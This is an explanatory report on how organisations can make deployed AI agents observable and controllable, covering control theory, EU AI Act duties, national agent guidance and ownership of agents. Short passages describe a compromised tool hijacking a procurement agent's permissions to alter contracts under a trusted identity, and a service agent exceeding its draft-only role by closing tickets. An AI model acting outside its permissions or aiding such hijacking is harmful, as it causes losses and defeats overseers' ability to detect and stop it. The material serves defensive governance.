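# Making AI Agents Observable and Controllable in the Organisations That Deploy Them

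## What observability and controllability mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses a language model (a program that produces text) to plan the steps of a task and carries them out through other software with limited human direction. For example, an agent can pay a refund to a shop's customer, rather than just explain the refund policy as a chatbot would. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents reported that their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

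A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent, whether it built the agent or bought it. It needs to know what its agent has done and be able to restrain it. Observability is how far people can work out from an agent's records and outputs what it did, on whose authority and why. Controllability is how far people can limit, redirect, pause, stop or reverse what it does. A deployer can have much of one and hardly any of the other.

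### How an agent carries out a task

Most agents have much the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts with the model and its instructions, which set out the agent's role and limits in ordinary sentences. Memory holds information from earlier steps or conversations. Planning is the model's trained ability to produce a series of steps for a task. Tools are connections that let the agent read data or change something in another system. In the May 2026 version, IMDA added controls and logging to these core components. The earlier version listed only the parts that make an agent work.

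This example and its figures are invented. A retailer runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day, around the clock. Each request takes ten calls to the model and ten tool calls (requests the agent makes to other software). Refunds above $200 make up 5% of requests, or 50 a day, and need a person's approval. The agent settles the other 950 alone. These average $50, so the agent can pay out up to $47,500 a day before anyone reviews a payment.

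Suppose a customer writes that a $48 kettle arrived cracked. An ordinary program around the model, often called a harness, sends the model a block of text containing the instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool. The model returns text that names a tool, in this case the order system, and fills in its input, the order number. The model can't call the tool itself, so the harness reads the reply, makes the call, adds the result to the block of text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step.

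For the kettle, the ten tool calls might open the case, find the order, check the delivery, fetch the refund policy, view the customer's photograph, look up earlier refunds, confirm that nobody has already returned the money, pay $48, email the customer and close the case. The first seven only read information, but the eighth moves money and the ninth sends an email that nobody can unsend. The model decided on each step after reading the result of the one before, rather than following a sequence that a programmer had written in advance. "Decided" here is shorthand for a computation and does not imply intention, a caution that Staufer and colleagues attach to their own use of such words.

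The harness is conventional software that runs between the model's reply and the payment, and a deployer can use it both to record a tool call and to refuse it.

### What an agent may do and how freely it decides

IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can choose how to reach a goal. A software agent that may search and read any file without asking, but cannot change one, has much autonomy and a small action-space. Another that may browse the web and modify files, with a person approving each step, has a larger action-space but less autonomy. The retailer can limit its agent's action-space by having the payment tool reject any refund above $200 that lacks an approval. The model then cannot issue a larger refund without approval, whatever it outputs. If only the instructions mention the limit,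 it holds only when the model follows them.

Autonomy depends partly on the instructions and partly on how closely people take part. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, which would look like this for the refund agent:

| Level | What the person does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Staff approve each of the ten tool calls |
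| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time | Staff approve every refund before the agent pays it |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | Staff approve only refunds above $200 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit afterwards | The agent pays all refunds and staff check some later |

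The retailer has chosen the third level, but it handles the $48 kettle refund as it would at the fourth, since no person sees the refund before it goes out. Assigning a level to each kind of action is therefore more accurate than assigning one to the whole agent. For refunds above $200, the retailer has a human-in-the-loop, because the agent must stop at a checkpoint and wait for approval. Below $200, it has at best a human-on-the-loop, a person who watches the agent run and can intervene.

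Other scales define the levels differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* also has four levels. In its example of scheduling a meeting, a level 3 agent sends the invitations on its own, logs what it did and notifies the user, whereas IMDA's third level still requires approval at critical steps. Staufer and colleagues draw on a scale of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A vendor's claim that a product is "level 3" therefore means little unless the vendor names the scale.

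### The origin of the terms in control theory

Observability and controllability are terms from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other changing systems. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman began with a physical object such as a car. Its inputs are what a driver can change, such as the steering wheel and the accelerator. Its outputs are what someone can measure directly, such as the speed. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that one must know now to predict what it will do next.

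Kalman defines a system as completely controllable if, from every state, some sequence of inputs brings it to rest at zero within a finite time. Gilbert (1963) quotes a broader wording from Kalman, that inputs can move the system from any initial state to any desired one. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs for a finite time is enough to determine its state exactly.

For linear systems there is a simple test. Write the system as

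dx/dt = Fx + Gu,  y = Hx,

where x holds the n numbers of the state, u the inputs and y the outputs, and F, G and H are constant matrices. Put G, FG, and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹G side by side. The rank of the resulting matrix, meaning the number of its independent columns, is the number of state variables that the inputs can reach. Stack H, HF, and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹, and the rank gives the number that the outputs reveal. Full control needs a first rank of n, and full observation needs a second rank of n.

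Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, gives an electrical circuit that fails both tests. One voltage source feeds a coil and a capacitor on parallel branches, and one meter reads the total current. With all component values set to 1, the magnetic flux x₁ in the coil and the charge x₂ on the capacitor obey

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + u,  y = x₁ − x₂ + u.

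The extra u in the reading does no harm, since the experimenter knows the voltage. The voltage pushes both quantities equally, so it can change their sum but not their difference. Apart from u, the meter reading depends only on the difference. Each rank is therefore 1 instead of the required 2. The sum is controllable but unobservable, while the difference is observable but uncontrollable. Kalman proved that every linear system divides in this way into four parts, one for each combination of the two properties, although some parts may be empty.

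### What carries over to agents

Observability and controllability are also independent of each other in AI agents, and an agent's state is likewise distinct from its outputs. A log is a time-stamped record of single events. A trace links the records of one task and shows which step led to which. Both are outputs, but the deployer also wants to know about the underlying state, such as the text that the model received before it chose to pay, or the permissions in force at that moment. If no record depends on some part of that state, the deployer cannot recover that part from the records.

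An agent has something like a state. As long as nobody retrains the model, much of what shapes the agent's next step is in the text that the harness sends to the model, and the deployer can store that text. The stored text narrows down what the agent will do next but doesn't predict it as Kalman's state would, because language models commonly pick at random among likely continuations.

Most of the mathematics of control theory does not carry over to AI agents. The rank test needs known matrices, which nobody has for a refund agent. Kalman worked with linear systems and wrote in 1963 that nothing was yet known about nonlinear ones in this context. Researchers later found criteria for nonlinear systems, but those also start from known equations. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes the transfer of control theory to language-model agents as recent and accelerating. The results so far are narrow.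 *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) compares several attempts, one of which has a formal certificate of stability for an agent that selects tools from a finite catalogue by a deterministic rule. The paper offers only empirical evidence for its own method, which adjusts the text that reaches the model, because the system being controlled is a language model with random outputs.

A more basic difficulty, according to *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026), is that it is unclear what kind of dynamical system an engineer should analyse if an AI component can change its tools, strategy or even objectives while it runs. The formal tests do apply in one case, the sparse Mamba models, whose design rests on equations like Kalman's. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), engineers can build controllability and observability into these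 models' internal states. However, those states are numbers inside the model, and a retailer could not use a full-rank result to find out whom its agent had paid.

The aims also differ. A deployer needs to be able to put its agent into a few particular states, rather than every possible one: stopped, restricted, or back at the last known good state (rollback). It also needs to do so quickly, while Kalman's definition requires only a finite time. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is closer to this practical sense. It covers observing a system's state and the process and cost of transferring control to a human or another external agent. Ideally, according to the specification, the transfer happens within reasonable time limits and with minimal interruption. For agents, then, "observable"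 and "controllable" refer to capabilities that a deployer can build and test, rather than to theorems about the agent.

### One property without the other

An agent can be observable without being controllable. Suppose a vendor runs the refund agent on its own servers, holds the payment credentials and offers no way to pause the agent at weekends, but gives the retailer a complete live trace. On a Saturday night the agent begins to pay refunds twice. Staff see each duplicate within seconds, with the customer's name and the amount, but can do nothing before Monday. If the agent doubled every small refund, the retailer would lose about $1,980 an hour.

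The retailer could instead run the agent itself, with a daily spending cap and a stop mechanism, a control outside the agent that pauses or disables it. But if the agent signs in with the same account as the bookkeeping software, and the payment records show only the account, staff cannot tell which refunds the agent made. The agent is controllable, because staff can halt it at once, but it is not observable. This also weakens their control, because staff who cannot identify the agent's refunds have little reason to halt it and cannot reverse the incorrect payments afterwards.

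*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a scenario close to the second case. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because these actions happen under a trusted identity, so the organisation detects the attack late. A stop mechanism would work on this agent, but the organisation would see no reason to use it until it detected the attack.

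In an illustrative case from the Government of Canada, a service agent is both observable and controllable. The agent is only allowed to draft replies, but during a surge in demand it causes tickets to close, because certain actions in the ticketing system can automatically mark a ticket as resolved. The agent pauses and alerts the team, which also has a stop button. Staff use the activity log to see what the agent did and reopen the affected cases. Without the log, the team could have stopped the closures but would have had to search for the clients who had received incomplete service.

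### Why ordinary software monitoring falls short

Companies already monitor whether their software's servers respond, how long replies take and how many requests end in errors. A refund to the wrong customer passes all of these checks because the payment system accepts a valid instruction and reports success.

An engineer also can't count on reproducing the mistake. Most software repeats a fault when given the same input, but an agent may act differently on an identical prompt. ASD's ACSC traces this to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. On a second run, the kettle request might end in a refund, a demand for a better photograph or a referral to staff. Even two plausible choices at each of ten steps give 1,024 possible sequences, and a test programme will cover few of them. Using several agents together makes testing harder, because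 tests of each agent alone could miss conflicts between them. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

Some agents also start sub-agents for parts of a task, and the people in charge may not see the whole chain of delegation. If the refund agent passes the photograph to a second agent that mistakes a shadow for a crack, the payment record will show the agent that paid, but the retailer may not have kept a record of the second agent's work, where the error occurred.

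An agent can also act too fast for a person to check every step. The retailer's agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, or one every 8.6 seconds on average. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 83 hours to review one day's calls, and the full records are larger and harder to read than a list of calls. Adding more approvals does not easily solve this, because IMDA warns that continuous oversight can lead to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

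The harness is the natural place to record what an agent does, but it can't record everything because, as ASD's ACSC points out, tools may operate outside the boundary of the agent's monitoring. The harness can record the request for a $48 refund, but the retailer also needs the payment system's records to learn what that system then did. Developers often publish little that would help a deployer that buys its agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

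## Which laws and guidance apply to a deployer

To tell whether a text binds it, a deployer needs to know who issued the text, whom it addresses, when it applies and what happens to an organisation that ignores it. The word "must" doesn't settle the question, because Australia's standard for agents uses it often but creates no duty for a private company. The EU AI Act, by contrast, binds even some companies with no office in Europe.

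If the retailer with the refund agent sells to customers in the EU, only a few duties of the AI Act apply to it, because the Act does not treat handling refunds as a high-risk use. The texts written specifically for agents, from Singapore, Canada, Australia and the Five Eyes cyber agencies, are only advice to a private retailer. Which laws and guidance apply changes if the retailer gives its agent a different job.

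### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act applies to providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market, and to systems whose outputs people use in the EU.

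Most of the Act's demanding obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, AI can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as a component that keeps a lift safe. It can also be intended for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, access to essential services and the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk, while the refund agent is not. But if the retailer let the refund agent judge which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would be assessing people's creditworthiness, a use listed in Annex III.

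The Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification and invited comments until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption, on its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The drafts show how the Commission interprets the Act, but a court could interpret it differently. The law firm Arthur Cox draws two points from them that matter for agents: a system's intended purpose determines its class, even before anyone has used it, and a human approver at the end does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

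Splitting the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk classification either. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that the draft treats connected agents with a joint purpose as one system. If one agent reads CVs, a second ranks the candidates and a third writes the rejections, all three belong to a high-risk system. Only a separable component with a strictly procedural or preparatory function may fall outside that system, such as one that converts the CVs to a common file format.

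General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a vendor may sell one product for many uses, including refunds and recruitment. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the draft treats such a system as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A deployer should therefore read the vendor's instructions as well as its sales pages before classifying its agent.

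Some rules apply whatever the agent's class. The Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents intended to interact with people or generate content. Among other things, providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The refund agent reads names, addresses and purchase histories, so the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, applies to it independently of the AI Act.

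### What providers and deployers must do

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that buys its agent is normally only a deployer, while one that builds an agent for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

The roles can also change after the purchase. If the vendor sold the agent only for refunds and the retailer uses it to assess creditworthiness, this change of intended purpose makes the agent a high-risk system and the retailer its provider. Under Article 25 as amended in 2026, the original vendor must then help, for instance with technical documentation and information on known failure modes. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the vendor owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. The retailer could then have all of a provider's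 obligations but little of the information needed to meet them.

For high-risk systems, the Act has separate rules for producing logs and keeping them. Article 12 requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, follow the system after its sale and monitor its operation. This is a design requirement, so it falls on the provider. Article 19 requires the provider, and Article 26 the deployer, to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, each to the extent that it controls them. If a vendor hosts the agent and keeps the logs, a deployer may comply with the retention rule without holding any records, and would need a contractual right to see them.

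Oversight duties are also divided between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse an output, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must use and monitor the system as the provider's instructions require.

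Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. In that case, it must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people too. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

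A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office, part of the Commission, stronger powers over certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office can order a company to explain its system and retain data and documents, and can impose periodic penalties if the company refuses.

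### When the high-risk duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for systems in Annex III and a year later for those in Annex I. Nine days before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which postponed both. According to its recitals, this was because the technical standards that would show providers how to comply were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and assess them.

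The amended *Article 113* sets the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, such as the recruitment agent
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, such as the safety component of a lift

The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both dates. Older advice can give an outdated deadline. For example, an article on deployers' evidence from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, still uses 2 August 2026.

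The Act will apply to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after that date. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A company that has used a recruitment agent since early 2027 should be careful about relying on this exemption, because vendors often replace an agent's model or add tools, and either change might be significant enough to end it.

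### Does Article 14 suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's oversight provisions poorly suited to systems that are meant to run largely independently of people. They trace the problem to the whole Act, which assumes that a boundary can be drawn around a system at deployment, that the system's risks then stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly among human actors. These assumptions are less likely to hold for an agent that chooses its own steps and tools.

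Applied to Article 14, the objection is that the stop button and the ability to detect anomalies help only if somebody understands what the agent is doing in time to halt it. The high-risk version of the retailer's agent, deciding on instalments as fast as the agent now handles refunds, would settle about 42 cases an hour. An overseer who noticed a fault after an hour could prevent further wrong decisions, but about 42 would already have reached customers. The overseer may not notice even then if each decision looks plausible on its own.

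Article 14 does not require a person to follow every step live, which no one could do at an agent's speed. It requires oversight in proportion to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context, and it allows the provider to build the measures into the system. A checkpoint before each refusal of credit, or a limit on the number of decisions per hour, could well count as an oversight measure, and both would work at the agent's speed.

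However, Article 14 doesn't specify which actions need a checkpoint, how quickly a stop must take effect or what a "safe state" is for an agent halfway through a payment. Technical standards could fill these gaps, but they are late, which is one reason for the postponement. A provider that reads the article as requiring only a dashboard and a stop button could easily describe its system as compliant even though the system would be hard to control.

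Article 26 gives deployers substantial work in staffing, monitoring, suspension and reporting, contrary to a second complaint that the Act demands little of them. Article 14 covers the design of the system, which is the provider's job. IAPP warns deployers that an organisational chart is no proof of oversight. It expects a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

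The complaint is stronger against the content of those duties. The deployer monitors the system based on the provider's instructions and implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the deployer usually knows the setting best, and that a model's developer cannot foresee risks that arise only from a particular combination of tools and environment. A vendor that wrote its instructions before the retailer connected a payment system may have left out the most important risk. The deployer can go further, but most of the oversight the Act prescribes is specified by a company that has never seen the deployment.

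In its published view on agents, the Commission explains why the Act applies to them, calls its considerations preliminary and mentions a tender for evaluating agents' safety and security. It leaves open whether a person can exercise the oversight that Article 14 describes. That question does not arise for the ordinary refund agent, because Article 14 does not apply to it.

### The guidance written for agents

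Guidance matters most where the Act imposes the fewest requirements. Singapore's guidance came first. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) records that the Minister for Digital Development and Information announced IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. The framework recommends measures to organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, and attaches no penalties. IMDA issued version 1.5 in May and treats the framework as a living document, open to comments and case studies.

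The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The agencies, which include the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They state whether each part is mainly for developers, vendors or operators. Most of a deployer's tasks are in the parts on deploying and operating agents. The agencies present their advice as recommendations and say that it is general and does not replace legal advice.

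Australia's second text is easier to misread. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian government on technology, announced it on 4 June as an addendum to an existing AI technical standard. The addendum sorts its criteria under "must" and "should". Under *Whole of AI lifecycle*, for example, agencies must make a human accountable for decisions that result from agents. Under *Monitor*, they must monitor agents continuously, while a "control tower", a central layer for watching and managing all agents, is only something they should set up.

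Yet the introduction to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* calls the text best practice guidance, which agencies are expected to apply together with the main standard. When the main standard came out, IDM's *Australian Agencies Get AI Governance Framework* reported that the agency "encouraged" departments to begin using it. So "must" marks what an agency has to do to follow the standard, not a statutory duty. Much of the detail is even less binding, because the list under a "must" often begins with "This may include". For example, the criterion on human accountability mentions auditable records that trace a decision back to an agent only in such a list.

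The mandatory requirements for Australian agencies come from a separate policy on the responsible use of AI in government. A Digital Transformation Agency statement, in a collection kept by ANU Cybernetics, describes the policy's rules on accountable officials and transparency statements as mandatory for departments and agencies. An agency should check the policy first, then use the addendum to work out how to apply it to AI agents.

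Canada has a similar arrangement. The Government of Canada's guide for federal departments and agencies is advisory, but it tells readers always to consult on whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat answers questions about the guide. The Directive binds the federal institutions within its scope. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or support the officials who make them, and requires an impact assessment before such a system goes into use. It would probably cover an agent that recommends whether to grant a benefit, even if an official signs the decision, but would not cover one that schedules staff meetings.

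The table compares the five texts. Only the last row creates legal duties for a private company.

| Text | Records | Named owner | Human approval | Stop mechanism | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, IMDA | Logging and monitoring of agents in use | Clear division of responsibilities; humans ultimately accountable | At significant checkpoints | Procedures for taking a faulty agent offline | Voluntary, for any deployer |
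| Five Eyes, ASD's ACSC and partners | Comprehensive logs that agents cannot alter | Legal accountability and risk ownership set out in policy | Before high-impact actions | Live interruption, automatic pauses and rollback | Advice to government and industry |
| Australia, Digital Transformation Agency | Auditable explanations of decisions | A human accountable for agents' decisions ("must") | Human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop ("must") | Fail-safes, with technical requirements for kill switches ("must") | Best practice that government agencies should apply |
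| Canada, Government of Canada | Full log in a system the agent cannot change | A named role, with a delegate for absences | Before the agent changes a system, unless impact is low and reversal trivial | Kill switch outside the agent | Advice to federal bodies; the Directive binds separately |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Competent overseers, but no single owner | No general approval step; overseers can override outputs | Stop button or similar; duty to suspend use if a risk appears | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

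The advisory texts are more specific about agents than the binding one. Canada's is the most concrete about ownership and when an agent must wait for approval, and a private company could adopt those parts almost unchanged. A contract can also make advice binding, for instance if a public body requires its suppliers to follow a particular framework.

### Low-risk tasks only, or safeguards that rise with the risk

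The texts agree on most practical measures but differ on which tasks a deployer should give to an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process is necessary. The retailer, for example, could refund everything under $20 by a fixed rule, without an agent.

Singapore sets no such ceiling. A deployer there chooses suitable uses, limits the agent's autonomy and access, and adds human approval at significant points, so a riskier task can go ahead with stronger safeguards. MDDI cites making a payment as an example of an action that brings new risks, and its approach is to manage them.

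The Five Eyes advice and Singapore's framework could lead to different designs for the refund agent. The Five Eyes agencies tell deployers to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and by that measure a single $48 refund is low-risk. The agent as a whole looks riskier because it can pay out $47,500 a day without review and handles customers' personal data. The agencies describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a scheduling component attached to a customer support agent, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. On a strict reading of their advice, the retailer would let the agent prepare refunds and have staff pay them. Under Singapore's framework, it could defend the present design, which requires approval only for refunds above $200.

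The underlying disagreement is about how far a deployer can trust its safeguards. The Five Eyes agencies consider current evaluation methods sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly representative of real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, a deployer cannot show that its safeguards have made a dangerous task acceptable, and keeping the agent away from the task is the only measure whose effect is certain. The opposing argument is that limiting agents to low-risk work gives up their benefits even where a human check would catch most errors. MDDI describes Singapore's approach as combining guardrails with space for innovation. The case for allowing riskier work depends on effective human checks, which alert fatigue can weaken.

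The agencies' low-risk limit makes most sense as a starting point that a deployer may relax as evidence accumulates. The agencies recommend phased deployment with growing access and autonomy, and for high-stakes actions they recommend agreement among several agents plus a person's approval. Neither recommendation would be of much use if agents never went beyond low-risk tasks. Their closing advice is to begin with such tasks. CISA (2026), the American cyber agency that co-wrote the guidance, omits the limit from its summary of recommendations, although ASD's ACSC (2026) includes it on the Australian page.

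Two of the Five Eyes governments also publish guidance closer to Singapore's. Canada's guide advises departments to explore low-risk internal work before higher-impact uses, and Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts that different uses need different levels of control. The retailer could reconcile the two approaches by starting its agent on drafts, then letting it pay refunds up to $20, and raising the limit towards $200 only if the error rate stays low at each stage.

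## Who in the organisation is responsible

If the retailer raises its agent's refund limit in stages, someone must decide whether the error rate is low enough, someone must measure it, and someone must halt the agent if the rate rises. These are separate duties. Whoever is accountable for the agent's outcomes must explain a wrong refund to a customer or regulator and correct it. Whoever keeps the agent's actions visible must make sure that complete records exist and reach the people who need them. Whoever intervenes refuses or reverses a payment, or pauses the agent.

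One person can rarely do all of this. The refund agent runs 168 hours a week, and an employee who works 40 hours is away for the other 128. The duties also need different skills, since the engineer who maintains the logs may know little about refund policy.

Organisations differ on who is responsible. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% said their organisation holds security or IT responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25% named development or engineering, and 18% named business or product owners. 15% were unsure. "Responsible" could mean different things. A security team might only have to revoke the agent's password, or it might also have to explain any resulting loss.

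### Dividing the work among teams

IMDA illustrates how a company could divide the work among four groups:

- **Decision makers**, such as board members and department heads, set the goals for agents, the permitted uses, the limits on data access and the escalation process.
- **Product teams** design, build and test the agent, monitor it after deployment and teach people to use it responsibly.
- **Cybersecurity teams** set baseline safeguards and regularly attack the system themselves to find weaknesses.
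- **Users**, such as employees who rely on the agent's output, attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

Monitoring after deployment therefore falls to the product team. The people who built the refund agent know what a normal case looks like and can often repair a faulty tool quickly. But they are checking their own work, and they have a reason to explain anomalies away because they want the product to succeed. The retailer can reduce this conflict of interest by having the team report error rates to someone outside the team who can restrict the agent, or by adding a central monitoring function.

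The division into four groups does not settle who is accountable if each group does its part and a wrong refund still goes out. IMDA describes an application at PwC Singapore in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the application serves a real business need, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for having human oversight in place. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers build the safeguards and watch for changes in the underlying model, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

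### Naming an accountable owner

A refund agent keeps paying out while its owner is on holiday, so someone has to cover for the owner. The Government of Canada asks for a named role that is accountable for both the agent's outcomes and its monitoring, with a delegate for absences and transitions and a documented escalation path. Ultimate accountability always rests with the designated human owner, even when the agent acts on its own within its approved permissions. The owner is therefore accountable for a wrong $48 refund even if no person approved it.

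In the Australian Government addendum, agents have responsibilities, meaning the actions and decisions assigned to them, while a human is accountable for the results. This accountability covers decisions that agents make autonomously across multiple steps and the outcomes of complex multi-agent systems. If the refund agent misreads a delivery date at its third tool call and pays the wrong customer at its eighth, the accountable human answers for the payment, even though no person made a decision in between.

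Australia's rule is more explicit than Canada's about the extent of accountability, but less explicit about who is accountable at any given time. Canada also makes one role accountable for monitoring, while Singapore assigns monitoring to the product team. Canada's and Singapore's approaches are compatible if the product team does the monitoring and the owner is accountable for whether it gets done.

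### Handovers where responsibility is lost

An agent can keep running after its owner has left. Under the Canadian guide, when someone leaves their role, the department or the government, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate their agents as part of offboarding. The only exception is an explicit transfer of ownership to another designated person. The rule also covers personal agents, such as one an employee set up to sort email. The department should also have a clear way to pause or deactivate agents whose ownership is uncertain.

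Pausing the refund agent would leave staff with 1,000 requests a day, so the retailer has a strong reason to name a new owner before the current one leaves. Many organisations appear unprepared for this. In a separate survey, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, while 82% of organisations had unknown agents running. The survey covered 418 IT and security professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells security for AI agents and benefits from alarming results.

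Permissions that expire offer some protection if the offboarding process fails. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The retailer could likewise make its agent's right to pay refunds expire every 90 days unless the owner renews it. An agent that nobody remembered to switch off would then lose access to the money.

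Sub-agents make the chain of responsibility longer. Under Canada's guide, the owner is accountable for them too. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposed framework for agents that pass work to one another, holds each agent responsible for the work it delegates. If agent A gives a task to B, B gives part of it to C, and C makes a mistake, A holds B accountable and B seeks redress from C. In a long chain, the person who gave the first instruction cannot reasonably audit the last agent, and the paper warns of an "accountability vacuum". It proposes "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for renewed authority.

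An agent can assume liability only if a company accepts that liability on its behalf, because software has no legal personality and cannot pay damages. The supplier of a photograph-checking agent could do so by contract, but the retailer's own agent could only halt. The owner should therefore approve in advance which sub-agents the refund agent may start, and the harness should stop the task if the agent tries to start any other.

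When two teams share an agent, each may assume the other is watching it. Suppose the retailer's finance department starts using the refund agent to recover overpayments from suppliers. IMDA warns that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual and have difficulty with an agent that acts for several people with different permissions. It advises organisations to record the capacity in which the agent acts and to prevent users from giving an agent more authority than they have. The retailer would need one owner for the whole agent and a record of which team requested each action. If the teams cannot agree on an owner, the retailer should run two agents. IMDA suggests a similar separation between an IT helpdesk and HR services.

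Shared accounts make such records hard to keep. In the survey of 228 professionals, 43% reported that agents use a shared or generic service account, and 31% that agents can operate under a human user's identity. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity. An owner cannot answer for an agent's actions if nobody can tell which actions were the agent's, which is one reason to keep an agent register.

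### When a supplier runs the agent

A deployer remains accountable for an agent that someone else operates. IMDA advises the deployer to set out each party's obligations in the contract, particularly on security, performance guarantees and data protection. The deployer should ask the supplier to disclose the agent's capabilities and how it handles data, and should ask for technical features such as narrowly limited access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and access history.

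For the refund agent, the contract should at least let the retailer see the records of any case and pause the agent at any hour. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, because the retailer's earlier tests may no longer apply.

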